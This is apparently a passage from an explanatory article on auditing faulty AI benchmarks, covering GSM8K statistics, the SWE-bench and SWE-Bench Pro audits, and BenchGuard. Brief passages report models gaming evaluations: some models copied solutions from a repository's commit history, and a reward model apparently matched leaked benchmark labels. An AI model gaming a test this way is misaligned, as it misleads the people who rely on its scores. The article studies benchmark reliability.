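A list of 50 questions can contain at most 57% of the 88 known faults in GSM8K, so a thorough audit has to review more than 50. Truong and colleagues found that all three statistics detect many faults near the top of the list, but the rate of detection then drops sharply. Each statistic also misses some faults that another finds. Flagging a question when any of the three statistics marks it as suspicious eventually finds more faults than requiring all three to do so, but the reviewer also reads more sound questions.

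Figures for the decline come from a larger study. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they fitted a curve for the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key:

$$P(\theta)=c+\frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the curve changes with ability, $c$ is the probability that a very weak model matches the answer key, and $d$ is that probability for a very strong model. They fitted the curve once with $d=1$, so that the strongest models always match the key, and once with $d=0$, so that the strongest models never match it. If the curve with $d=0$ fits the responses better, the key may be wrong.

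This method flagged 874 questions. The answer key was wrong or disputable for 93% of the 437 most suspicious questions and for 81% of all 874, so precision in the second half of the list was about 69%. Many questions near the end of the list have no single best answer. About 3% of the unflagged questions were also faulty, so recall was roughly 55%.

GPT-5.4 rather than a person decided which keys were faulty, using the judgements of several strong models. Its labels are therefore likely to agree with the strong models in the response matrix. Land and Bikel got nearly the same ranking after removing GPT-5.4 from the matrix, but the models may still share mistakes.

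Their results on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K suggest that recall can be much lower than 55%. The method flagged only five of 1,317 questions. If the full set contains faults at the rate found in GSM8K-Platinum, about 115 questions should be faulty. The multiple-choice format probably hides many of them. The wrong options come from older models' mistakes, so they may not include the answer a strong model would give instead of the key. The options can also show which reading of an ambiguous question its author intended.

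### The cost of the responses

The computing costs almost nothing. Hardy and colleagues computed the tetrachoric correlations for GSM8K in 190 seconds and a set of other statistics in 22 seconds.

The main cost is collecting responses from the recommended 60 to 80 models. These should include large models and come from at least ten organisations. For 1,000 questions, that means 60,000 to 80,000 answers. The twelve-model check on MMLU covered more than five times as many questions with about the same number of answers.

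This many models are needed because a correlation from a small sample is very noisy. Suppose a sound question has a true item-total correlation of 0.2. Its measured correlation would be negative about a quarter of the time with twelve independent models, but less than 4% of the time with 80. Human exams typically have thousands of test takers, so their designers rarely face this problem.

Models aren't independent, so a second one from the same company may add little information. When Truong and colleagues drew random groups of models for GSM8K, precision among the top 50 rose with the number of models and the number of organisations, and rose further as they included larger and more recent models. To avoid near-copies, Land and Bikel removed models until no two had a correlation of 0.8 or more between their marks. They still consider their 114 models to be worth fewer than 114 independent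 ones.

Leaderboards already supply the responses for some benchmarks. The calculation needs each model's mark on each question, not just average scores, and all models must have answered the same questions under the same grader. HELM has such records for all nine benchmarks, although only about 40 models had been tested on AIR-Bench and ThaiExam, fewer than Truong and colleagues recommend. Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of evaluation results, also accepts marks for individual questions.

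New and private benchmarks have no such records, and creating them may be too expensive for agent tasks. If one run costs a few hundred dollars, 60 runs cost tens of thousands, which would pay for a lot of expert review.

A smaller panel may be good enough. In Land and Bikel's study, precision among the top 100 questions stayed about the same with half of the models and fell only gradually as more were removed. They also ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key. Among the top 200 questions in that ranking, 91.5% had wrong keys, compared with 95% for the fitted curves and 73.5% for a count over all models. An auditor who has to pay for every response should probably run ten strong models and skip the correlations.

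Large response matrices can also expose models that may have learned the answer key. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which score responses for use in training, on questions that ask which of several responses is better. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the key on 78% of the flagged questions, while comparable models matched it on 38%. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Such a model also weakens the audit, because it is strong and still matches the key on faulty questions.

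Truong and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis every quarter as new models come out. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author, told Stanford HAI that reactions had been "mixed" and that many benchmark developers are reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

### Adding model inspection

To save reviewers' time, Truong and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, examine questions along with their answer keys and several models' responses. They asked it to decide whether each question was valid and, if not, whether the problem was ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a grading fault. It also had to give a short reason that a person could check.

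The paper tested this on the first 100 questions of GSM8K. People judged about 30 of them invalid. Going by the published percentages, 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. The paper reports that the model identified invalid questions with 98% precision.

That 98% figure is probably the share of the 100 verdicts that were correct. It can't be precision in the usual sense, because with about 30 invalid questions, a single false alarm would lower precision from 100% to 97%. If the two mistakes were both false alarms, precision was about 94%, and if both were misses, recall was about 93%.

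Either result would be good, but the task was easy. o1 could find the grading fault in the popsicle question without solving the problem. It only had to notice from the model responses in its prompt that the grader had rejected "$7.00" when the key was 7. The test contained only two faults of other kinds, far too few to measure how well the method finds them.

To find a subtle error, the inspecting model must know more than the person who wrote the key. GSM8K is easy enough that o1 can solve nearly every problem, so o1 might find wrong keys there too. On MMLU, where questions require specialist knowledge, the best 2024 model that Gema and colleagues tried raised about five false alarms for each real defect. Current models are much better, but the GSM8K test doesn't show how well they would inspect questions they can't answer reliably.

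Most of the 28 grading faults probably come from a few flaws in one grader, and a programmer could fix many of them at once by making it treat 7.00 and 7 as equal.

These 100 questions also cast doubt on the earlier results. If about 30% of all GSM8K questions are invalid under HELM's grader, the 997 questions contain roughly 300 faults, rather than 88 or 104. A reviewer who picked 50 questions at random would then find about 15 faulty ones, so a useful ranking has to find many more. The 88 known faults are still a fair test of whether the statistics find ambiguous questions and wrong keys, but they provide little evidence about recall for grading faults.

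### False alarms and missing signals

A sound question can have a low or negative correlation with the rest of the benchmark because it tests a different skill. Suppose a benchmark has 90 questions on mathematics and ten on Thai customs, and the models that know Thai customs best are small and weak at mathematics. The ten questions would look as though they had wrong answer keys.

Truong and colleagues work out when this can happen. Let $\lambda_j$ be a list of weights that shows how much question $j$ depends on each skill, and let $\Sigma$ contain the variances and covariances of the skills across models. The covariance between the marks on two questions then has approximately the same sign as

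$$\lambda_j^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\lambda_k.$$

If no skill ever makes a question harder and models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, the association between two questions can't be negative. It can be close to zero when the questions depend on unrelated skills, which is enough to move a sound question up the list. In the Thai example, the two skills are negatively related, so the association becomes negative. For benchmarks that cover very different skills, Hardy and colleagues recommend analyzing each topic separately, which leaves fewer questions to compare but makes the comparisons more meaningful.

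Deleting flagged questions without reading them would therefore be especially harmful, because the remaining questions would be more alike and the benchmark would measure fewer skills than its designers intended.

Tempting wrong answers produce false alarms even within one subject. On a four-option question, weak models that guess at random match the key 25% of the time. If stronger models know enough to fall for the same wrong option, they match it less often. The response matrix then looks the same as it would with a wrong key, and adding more models won't distinguish the two cases. For this reason, Land and Bikel treat their flags as a list of questions to review. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise describes response statistics as a screening step to combine with a check of the content.

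Very easy questions carry little information. If 89 of 90 models pass a question, its item-total correlation depends entirely on which model failed. Even if that model's total is two standard deviations below average, the correlation is only 0.21. If a strong model failed because of a slip, the correlation is negative and the question looks faulty.

If every model fails a question, the correlation is undefined, because the marks don't vary and the formula divides zero by zero. Some of the clearest errors are in this group of questions. One GSM8K answer key gives the total of four sums of money as $2,280, but the correct total is $2,180. Models have to write out their own answers, so a model is unlikely to arrive at $2,280 by guessing. If none did, the statistics would miss this error.

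Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions (8%) before fitting their curves because every model except the reward models gave the same answer to each. Most of these answers matched the key. They separately analysed the questions where the shared answer differed from the key, since unanimous disagreement with the key is a sign of an error, as it was on MMLU.

An auditor should do the same, which requires the models' actual answers. Scores alone aren't enough, because every model can score zero on a question either when the key is wrong or when the question is too hard. If the models all give the same answer, the key is the first thing to check, whereas widely scattered answers suggest a hard or unclear question.

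## SWE-bench: engineers and AI agents review the same tasks

Response statistics are often too expensive to collect for agent tasks. Auditors of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks for agents, have instead asked software engineers to read the tasks and, more recently, also used AI agents to investigate them.

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub) that a developer resolved. The developer's code change serves as the reference solution.

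### How hidden tests mark a solution

The agent receives the issue's text and the project's code as it was before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the developer's change and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has fixed the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the change, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent has to pass every test in both groups.

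Developers wrote these tests to check their own solutions, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of an overly strict test from the project pylint. The issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import the function `get_annotation`, which the developer created during the fix and which does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error.

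One task with an underspecified prompt comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The developer's change resolved three issues with one function, but the prompt includes only one of them, about a missing root of an equation. The tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only that issue will fail. OpenAI originally classified this as a fault in the tests and later renamed the category "underspecified prompts".

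### The 2024 review

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how well the issue specifies the task and one for whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. A rating of 2 or 3 meant a severe problem. OpenAI used the worst of the three developers' ratings, so a single developer could remove a task.

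This rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting tasks with other major problems, it removed 68.3% in total, which left about 539. OpenAI kept as many of the harder tasks as possible and filled the remaining places at random to make SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase came from the new set having easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

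OpenAI acknowledged that the rule probably removed many sound tasks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reuses the engineers' labels, shows that the three engineers reviewing a task rarely all agreed on a fault. All three called the issue unclear in only 61 of the roughly 650 tasks that at least one of them flagged for it, and all three called the tests unfair in 321 of about 1,040. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.21–0.24 for the issues and 0.41 for the tests.

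Such a strict rule should let few defects through. If each engineer independently noticed half of the defects, all three would miss only one in eight. But engineers can miss the same defects. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that two of its authors reviewed the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three engineers had accepted. They removed 148 (22%), either because a test required an exact error message that the issue doesn't give or because the two couldn't agree on the task.

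Oliva and colleagues estimate that the review took 2,265 hours and cost about $170,000, assuming that three engineers and a moderator each spent 20 minutes on every task at $75 per hour. OpenAI doesn't mention a moderator in its description of the procedure, since it took the worst rating. Without a moderator, the estimate falls to 1,699 hours and about $127,000, or $75 per task. When Oliva and colleagues labelled 840 similar tasks themselves, with two people on each, they needed 882 hours, or about 32 minutes per judgement, and agreement between the two people was also low.

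### The February 2026 audit

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with a top score of 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

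They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks. Of these, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention, and seven had other faults. In 2024, three engineers had accepted every one of these tasks. The defect rate for the full benchmark is therefore at least

$$\frac{82}{500}=16.4\%.$$

The true rate could be much higher, because this audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole set either, because a model is more likely to fail a flawed task. The overall rate depends on what share of the flawed tasks o3 had trouble with. If that share was 90%, the benchmark contains about 91 flawed tasks, or 18% of the total. If it was 50%, there are 164, or 33%.

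A model can consistently solve a flawed task if it guesses the function name that the tests expect, if the tests are too lenient, or if it saw the solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. A sample of a model's failures will not include flawed tasks that the model solves from memory.

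In an earlier study, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed 40 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. Applying that rate to all unsolved tasks gave an error rate of 6% for the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised it to 10%. They concluded that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. The calculation assumes that no task solved by at least three submissions is flawed. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, more than the upper estimate of 50, although Brand and Denain had deliberately judged tasks strictly.

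### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes several precautions against the faults of its predecessor. People wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where relevant, named the functions and classes that the tests expect. They also reviewed the tests and removed those that were irrelevant or too broad.

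In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined each task's prompt and tests along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two parallel reviews.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task inside its code repository. They could run the tests, read nearby code and study how earlier attempts had failed. Access to the code is useful because a project's conventions often resolve apparent ambiguities in the prompt. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task, and OpenAI looked further into cases where the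 engineers disagreed or were unsure.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed | 286 | 286 |
| Called broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Low-coverage tests, share of all 731 tasks | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% of the benchmark. The totals also limit how much the reviews can have disagreed. Since both covered the same 286 tasks, they must have agreed on at least

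$$200+249-286=163$$

broken tasks, and at most 200. Taking the engineers' verdicts as the reference set, the agent review had a precision of at least 82%, and it found between 65% and 80% of the broken tasks among those flagged. So it was a reasonable substitute for 1,430 engineer reviews, but it missed at least a fifth of what the engineers found. OpenAI doesn't give the cost of running the agents.

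In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the fault categories that the agent review assigned. OpenAI's figure is about the kind of fault, not whether the task is broken, although The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* presents it as the two sides agreeing on 74% of cases. The four categories are overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. In one OpenLibrary task with a misleading prompt, the prompt specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

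The overlap is weaker evidence than a root-cause match, because two reviewers could both report an overly strict test but mean different tests. But a category mismatch doesn't always mean that one side was wrong, because the engineers often chose several labels for a task and some faults fit more than one category.

The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, compared with about 30 in the agent review. Such faults are probably harder to find from model attempts. If a test is too strict, the reviewer may see a working solution in a failed attempt, next to the resulting error message. An attempt that passes a lenient test gives no such sign, so the reviewer has to think of an incomplete solution and check whether it would pass.

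### What the filter saved and what it may have missed

Having five engineers review all 731 tasks would have required 3,655 reviews. The filter reduced this to

$$286\times5=1{,}430,$$

a saving of 2,225 reviews, or 61%. At the 20 minutes and $75 per hour that Oliva and colleagues assume, the saving is about 740 hours and $56,000. The actual saving was probably larger, because SWE-Bench Pro tasks are more complex. Their reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files.

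Neither of the deeper reviews covered the other 445 tasks, so the audit's recall is unknown. If 5% of them are broken, there are 22 more broken tasks, and the engineers' 249 are 92% of the total. If 20% are broken, there are 89 more, recall is 74%, and the defect rate for the whole benchmark is 46% rather than 34%. Having engineers review a random sample of the 445 would have narrowed this range.

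I expect low-coverage tests to be the most common fault among those 445 tasks, since the filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts.

All three inputs to the filter can also look sound when the environment is faulty. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history (its record of past code changes). None of OpenAI's four categories covers this fault. An auditor can find it by reading successful attempts or by checking whether the solution is still in the repository.

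### How reliable are the engineers?

The engineers' count of 249 is a better reference than the agents' 200, but the engineers weren't fully independent of the automated analysis. OpenAI had them form a judgement from the prompt, tests and reference solution before they could consult the pipeline's analysis. They recorded their labels only after this second step, so the analysis could have changed some of their answers. Publishing their first judgements separately would have shown how often this happened. By contrast, the experts in Nahum and colleagues' study of factual consistency never saw the models' labels.

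The engineers also reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have led them to expect faults. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks. This could mean that the filter was extremely precise, or that engineers find something wrong with most tasks they examine closely. In 2024, for 68% of tasks chosen at random, at least one of three engineers objected. Including some unflagged tasks, without identifying them, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

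Even maintainers, who know a project very well and decide which changes it accepts, make inconsistent judgements about its code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 in which four maintainers reviewed code changes for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, and METR didn't tell them which were which. The projects had accepted all 47 human-written changes years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, or about 32.

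Some of these rejections have causes other than inconsistency. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and a project's standards may have changed since the original decision. Many of the rejected changes were also close to acceptable. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to ready. A yes-or-no verdict on a nearly acceptable change depends on how strict the reviewer is, as does a verdict on a benchmark task with a slightly unclear prompt.

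If engineers judge tasks this inconsistently, the rule for combining their verdicts has a large effect. Suppose each engineer objects to a sound task 30% of the time and to a broken one 70% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Sound tasks rejected | Broken tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer decides | 30% | 70% |
| Any one of three objects | 66% | 97% |
| At least three of five object | 16% | 84% |

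The 2024 rule suits a team that has plenty of tasks and wants a clean subset, but it would badly overstate the defect rate of an existing benchmark. Real engineers also often miss the same defects, so the rule would catch fewer broken tasks than the table suggests, as the 82 broken tasks found later in SWE-bench Verified show.

METR also provides some evidence on how often the tests are wrong. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found difficult, and an overly strict test doesn't change the result when the agent's solution is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random. A 95% interval around one in 27 runs from about 0% to 19%, which includes OpenAI's minimum of 16% for the full benchmark.

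The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, after adjusting for the 68% baseline. Many rejections were for poor code quality, which SWE-bench isn't designed to measure. Other rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Those cases suggest that SWE-bench Verified also has low-coverage tests, which an audit of failed tasks is likely to miss.

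### Agents tested against the 2024 labels

OpenAI's agent review included a researcher, so it doesn't show how well agents would do alone. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* measures this on 165 SWE-bench tasks where the three engineers in 2024 had agreed on whether the tests were fair. They had called the tests unfair in 56 tasks and fair in 109. The table shows the results for five methods, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. The counts in it are calculated from the paper's F1 scores and false-alarm rates.

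| Method | Unfair tests found | Fair tests wrongly flagged | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 4 of 56 | 3 of 109 | $0.002 |
| Claude Code | 11 of 56 | 5 of 109 | $0.009 |
| Codex | 17 of 56 | 5 of 109 | $0.012 |
| SPICE | 50 of 56 | 26 of 109 | $0.009 |
| ExLabel | 52 of 56 | 23 of 109 | $0.007 |

Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents that can explore the whole repository, but they missed most of the unfair tests. SPICE, the tool by Oliva and colleagues, uses a structured prompt that includes relevant code from the repository and explains how to assess tests. ExLabel, the paper's own method, goes through tasks that engineers have already labelled, records lessons from its mistakes and looks up the relevant ones for each new task. One lesson is that a test shouldn't require details missing from the task prompt.

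The large difference in recall suggests that an agent needs the auditor's standard as well as the code. By default, these agents are more lenient than engineers, as OpenAI's agent review was. Teaching them the standard also increases their false alarms, but even the most expensive method in the table costs about a cent per task, compared with an estimated $75 for three engineers.

These results are probably better than an auditor would get on a new benchmark. The test excludes every task on which the engineers disagreed, as well as tasks that conflicted with the rule about error messages. On tasks in seven other programming languages, ExLabel's F1 with the same model fell from 0.79 to 0.40. F1 fell partly because unfair tests were rarer there (18% of tasks instead of 34%), but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 21% to 30%.

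An auditor may not need a model to find the most mechanical of these faults. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) describes a static checker that detects tests that depend on a name, file path or exact text missing from the prompt. The checker has 89.2% precision and 92.9% recall.

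## BIXBench and ScienceAgentBench: language models compared with expert revisions

Most of the SWE-bench audits gave a verdict on each task. BenchGuard, which Tu and colleagues built for agent benchmarks, instead lists findings. Each finding describes one fault, cites the lines that show it and suggests a repair, so an evaluator can check whether the tool identified the same root causes as human experts.

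Tu and colleagues tested it on two scientific benchmarks. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks in which an agent writes a Python program to analyse data from fields such as chemistry and geography. BIXBench has 205 bioinformatics questions that an agent answers by analysing a dataset.

### One model call, six steps

BenchGuard makes a single model call per task. The prompt contains the task's files and takes the model through six steps.

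1. **Understand the task.** Work out from the instruction what the agent has to compute and what output it has to produce.
2. **Check the reference solution.** Go through the program line by line and see whether it uses the right files, columns, method and output format.
3. **Check the evaluation.** See whether the script measures what the instruction asks for, accepts all valid formats and has sensible tolerances.
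4. **Check the instruction.** Look for missing information, but ignore anything an agent could discover by opening the data, such as a column name. A missing significance threshold counts, because the data can't reveal it.
5. **Check the environment.** Look for wrong file paths, missing packages and excessive resource needs.
6. **Consolidate.** Merge two findings if one repair would resolve both, and split a finding if it contains two faults that need separate repairs.

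The model also rates each finding's severity and its own confidence, and leaves out findings with a confidence below 0.3.

Task 12 of ScienceAgentBench shows why the model needs all the files at once. The instruction is to give drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of text, but the evaluation script checks for drug names, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Neither file looks wrong on its own, so a reviewer has to compare them to notice the fault.

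### The BIXBench reference set

The reference set for BIXBench comes from Phylo, a company that develops an AI agent for biology. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) explains that the company sampled questions from BIXBench, reviewed them with several domain experts, removed some, revised others and released a set of 50. Phylo had revised 17 of these 50, rewording all 17 questions and correcting the answers to four of them.

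Tu and colleagues split the 17 revisions into 24 issues that could be repaired separately. Twenty-one involve missing or ambiguous information, such as a question about "benign" gene variants that doesn't specify whether "likely benign" ones count. The other three are errors in the reference solution, which in one case treats a gene as protein-coding when it isn't.

This list leaves out several kinds of defect. Phylo removed some faulty questions, so they aren't among the 50. It also deliberately left gaps that it thought a competent expert could fill. Phylo revised only questions and answers, so the list also omits any faults in the evaluation scripts.

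The experts were independent of BIXBench's creators, but three of BenchGuard's six authors work at Phylo. Phylo published its revisions before the BenchGuard paper and doesn't mention using the tool, so the revisions probably don't come from the audit. Tu and colleagues refined the fault categories in BenchGuard's prompt while auditing these same two benchmarks, so recall on a new benchmark could be lower.

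### Price and recall

Five models audited the 50 tasks. Another model call then compared each finding with the issues experts had found in that task. A match is exact if the finding identifies the same root cause, and partial if it identifies the right part of the task but not the fault.

| Model | Cost | Exact recall | Partial-or-better recall | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | $0.53 | 45.8% | 95.8% | 114 |
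| GPT-5.4 | $1.92 | 50.0% | 87.5% | 102 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.31 | 37.5% | 58.3% | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.64 | 33.3% | 58.3% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.98 | 54.2% | 79.2% | 66 |
| All five | $14.38 | 83.3% | 95.8% | 383 |

A higher price did not always mean higher accuracy. Sonnet cost seven times as much as Flash but exactly matched fewer of the 24 issues, eight against 11. Opus matched the most, 13, at 11 times the cost of Flash.

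This ranking changed when Tu and colleagues repeated the audit with short summaries of agents' attempts added to the prompt. Flash rose from 11 exact matches to 16, and Opus fell from 13 to 8. These results can't establish which model is the best auditor, because there were only 24 issues and the scores changed so much between runs.

Flash achieved a partial-or-better recall of 95.8% for 53 cents, partly because it reported so many findings. It reported missing information 78 times in 50 tasks, and 21 of the 24 issues are missing or ambiguous information, so it was likely to have a finding in roughly the right place. The judging model also had instructions to choose "partial" over "unrelated" when in doubt. A partial match may still lead a reviewer to the fault, but the reviewer has to finish the diagnosis.

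### Pooling the models

All five models' combined findings have much higher exact recall than any single model's. The table shows how many of the 24 issues remain if an auditor counts only those that more than one model found.

| Models that must find the issue | Exact matches | Partial or better |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 20 | 23 |
| At least two | 15 | 23 |
| At least three | 11 | 21 |

Accepting findings from any of the five models raises the number of exact matches from Opus's 13 to 20, but it also adds 317 findings, about 45 for each additional match. If partial matches count, Flash alone covers 23 issues and the other four models add none. Using all five would then cost a team 27 times as much as using Flash alone, and the team would have to read more than three times as many findings for the same recall.

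Requiring three models to agree yields fewer exact matches than using Opus alone, partly because the models find different problems. All seven findings that a model used as a grader might reject valid alternatives to the reference method came from GPT-5.4. The two Claude models produced 30 of the 36 findings about evaluations that ignore randomness in the results. A majority vote would discard most findings that only one model family tends to produce, whether they are right or wrong.

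The figure of 20 exact matches also depends on the judge. Tu and colleagues originally used Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was one of the auditors. The pool had 19 exact matches with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so exact recall ranged from 71% to 83% across the three judges. When partial matches were included, the total was 23 or 24 under every judge. The researchers checked the original 20 exact matches by hand and found no mistakes.

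One of the 24 issues, an ambiguous "frequency ratio" in a question about bacterial strains, was not found by any model. The models are good at spotting contradictions between files, but finding this issue required recognising that a biologist could read the phrase in more than one way.

Like pooling, using a coding agent can raise exact recall. Tu and colleagues gave the same audit method to Codex and Claude Code, which can explore the benchmark's files themselves. On BIXBench, Codex exactly matched 20 of the 24 issues, as many as the five-model pool, and Claude Code matched 14. Wang and colleagues' agentic auditor, running on Opus 4.6, matched 15. Claude Code did better than Codex on ScienceAgentBench, where it matched ten of 12 defects and Codex matched seven.

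### An hour of triage

Of the pool's 383 findings, 272 matched none of the expert issues even partially. Tu and colleagues sorted them as follows.

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information the environment already provides | 44 |
| Valid clarification that doesn't affect scoring | 44 |
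| Concrete contradiction that changes the answer | 24 |

The 24 findings in the last group are repeated reports of problems in five tasks that the experts had not revised. In one task, the question is about a jackdaw, but the expected answer appears to belong to a zebra finch. In another, the evaluation script removes the minus sign from negative answers. Tu and colleagues call these strong possible inconsistencies because nobody has confirmed them. If all five tasks are defective, the total rises from 17 to 22 of 50.

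The reviewers sorted the 272 findings in less than an hour, or at most 13 seconds per finding, compared with 67 seconds per label for the ImageNet experts. Sorting was faster because each finding cites its evidence and many findings describe the same problem. The reviewers also knew the benchmark well, and a newcomer would probably need longer.

A new audit would have no expert list for setting aside the 111 matched findings, so people would have to read all 383. At the same pace, that would take up to 85 minutes. At the $75 per hour that Oliva and colleagues assumed for software engineers, the reading would cost about $105, seven times as much as the model calls. Flash produced the most findings, 114, and reading them would cost about $31. A cheaper model therefore saves a team little unless it also produces fewer findings to read.

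### Why precision measures agreement

Tu and colleagues calculate precision only from findings on the 17 revised tasks. This measures how often a finding is useful when the task is already known to be defective, but reviewers starting a new audit don't know which tasks are defective. Readers can work out how many findings concerned the other 33 tasks from the published totals. Partial matches count as agreement in this table.

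| Model | Findings on 17 revised tasks | Share that match a revision | Findings on other 33 tasks | Share of all findings that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 42 | 83% | 72 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 56% | 59 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 76% | 26 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 60% | 28 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 68% | 35 | 32% |
| All five | 163 | 68% | 220 | 29% |

Flash has the highest reported precision, but it produced nearly as many findings per task on the unrevised tasks (2.2) as on the revised ones (2.5), so its number of findings is a weak indicator of which tasks are defective. Sonnet produced about twice as many findings per task on the revised tasks as on the unrevised ones. The five models have almost the same precision when all findings are counted.

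Both percentages measure how often the models agreed with the experts, which can differ from how often they were right. For one question about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", the reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3. An agent that follows the question would keep them and could get a different answer. All five models reported this, but the experts left the task unchanged, so all five reports count as wrong. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's author had a good scientific reason for dropping the samples, but the question doesn't mention that they should be dropped.

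The experts can also be too strict. One question asks for the difference in median "treeness", a measure of how clearly an evolutionary tree resolves, between fungi and animals. The experts added that the answer should be a decimal rather than a percentage. The model that grades this question already accepts both, so the change was arguably unnecessary. It still counts as one of the 24 issues, so an auditor that reasonably doesn't flag it loses four percentage points of recall.

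The expert list contains no evaluation faults, which affects some models more than others. Of GPT-5.4's 102 findings, 43 were about the evaluation, compared with 14 of Flash's 114. This probably contributes to GPT-5.4's low agreement with the experts. Many of these findings were unimportant, but the one about the missing minus sign, if correct, affects scores. For these reasons, Tu and colleagues call their BIXBench precision a "human alignment rate".

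Some defects may be missing from both lists. None of the 383 findings concerned the environment, but Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, reviewed all 205 BIXBench tasks and found that some disagreements between agents and answer keys came from changes in software or external databases.

### ScienceAgentBench: finding the same defects twice

BenchGuard's recall looks even better on ScienceAgentBench. Opus found ten of the 12 known defects, and the other four models found seven each. Together, the five models found 11, at a cost of $22.72. When they could also see a program that an agent had written for each task, they found all 12, at a cost of $27.57.

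But the 12 defects are on the list because BenchGuard's audit found them. Tu and colleagues sent their findings to the benchmark's authors, who confirmed these 12. Running the same tool again and recovering them shows that its results are fairly repeatable. It does not show what share of all defects the tool can find. If the benchmark contains $D$ defects, recovering all 12 gives a true recall of

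$$\frac{12}{D},$$

which is 100% if $D$ is 12, 50% if it is 24 and 20% if it is 60. The measured recall is 100% in all three cases. The BIXBench figures are more informative because the experts compiled that list separately.

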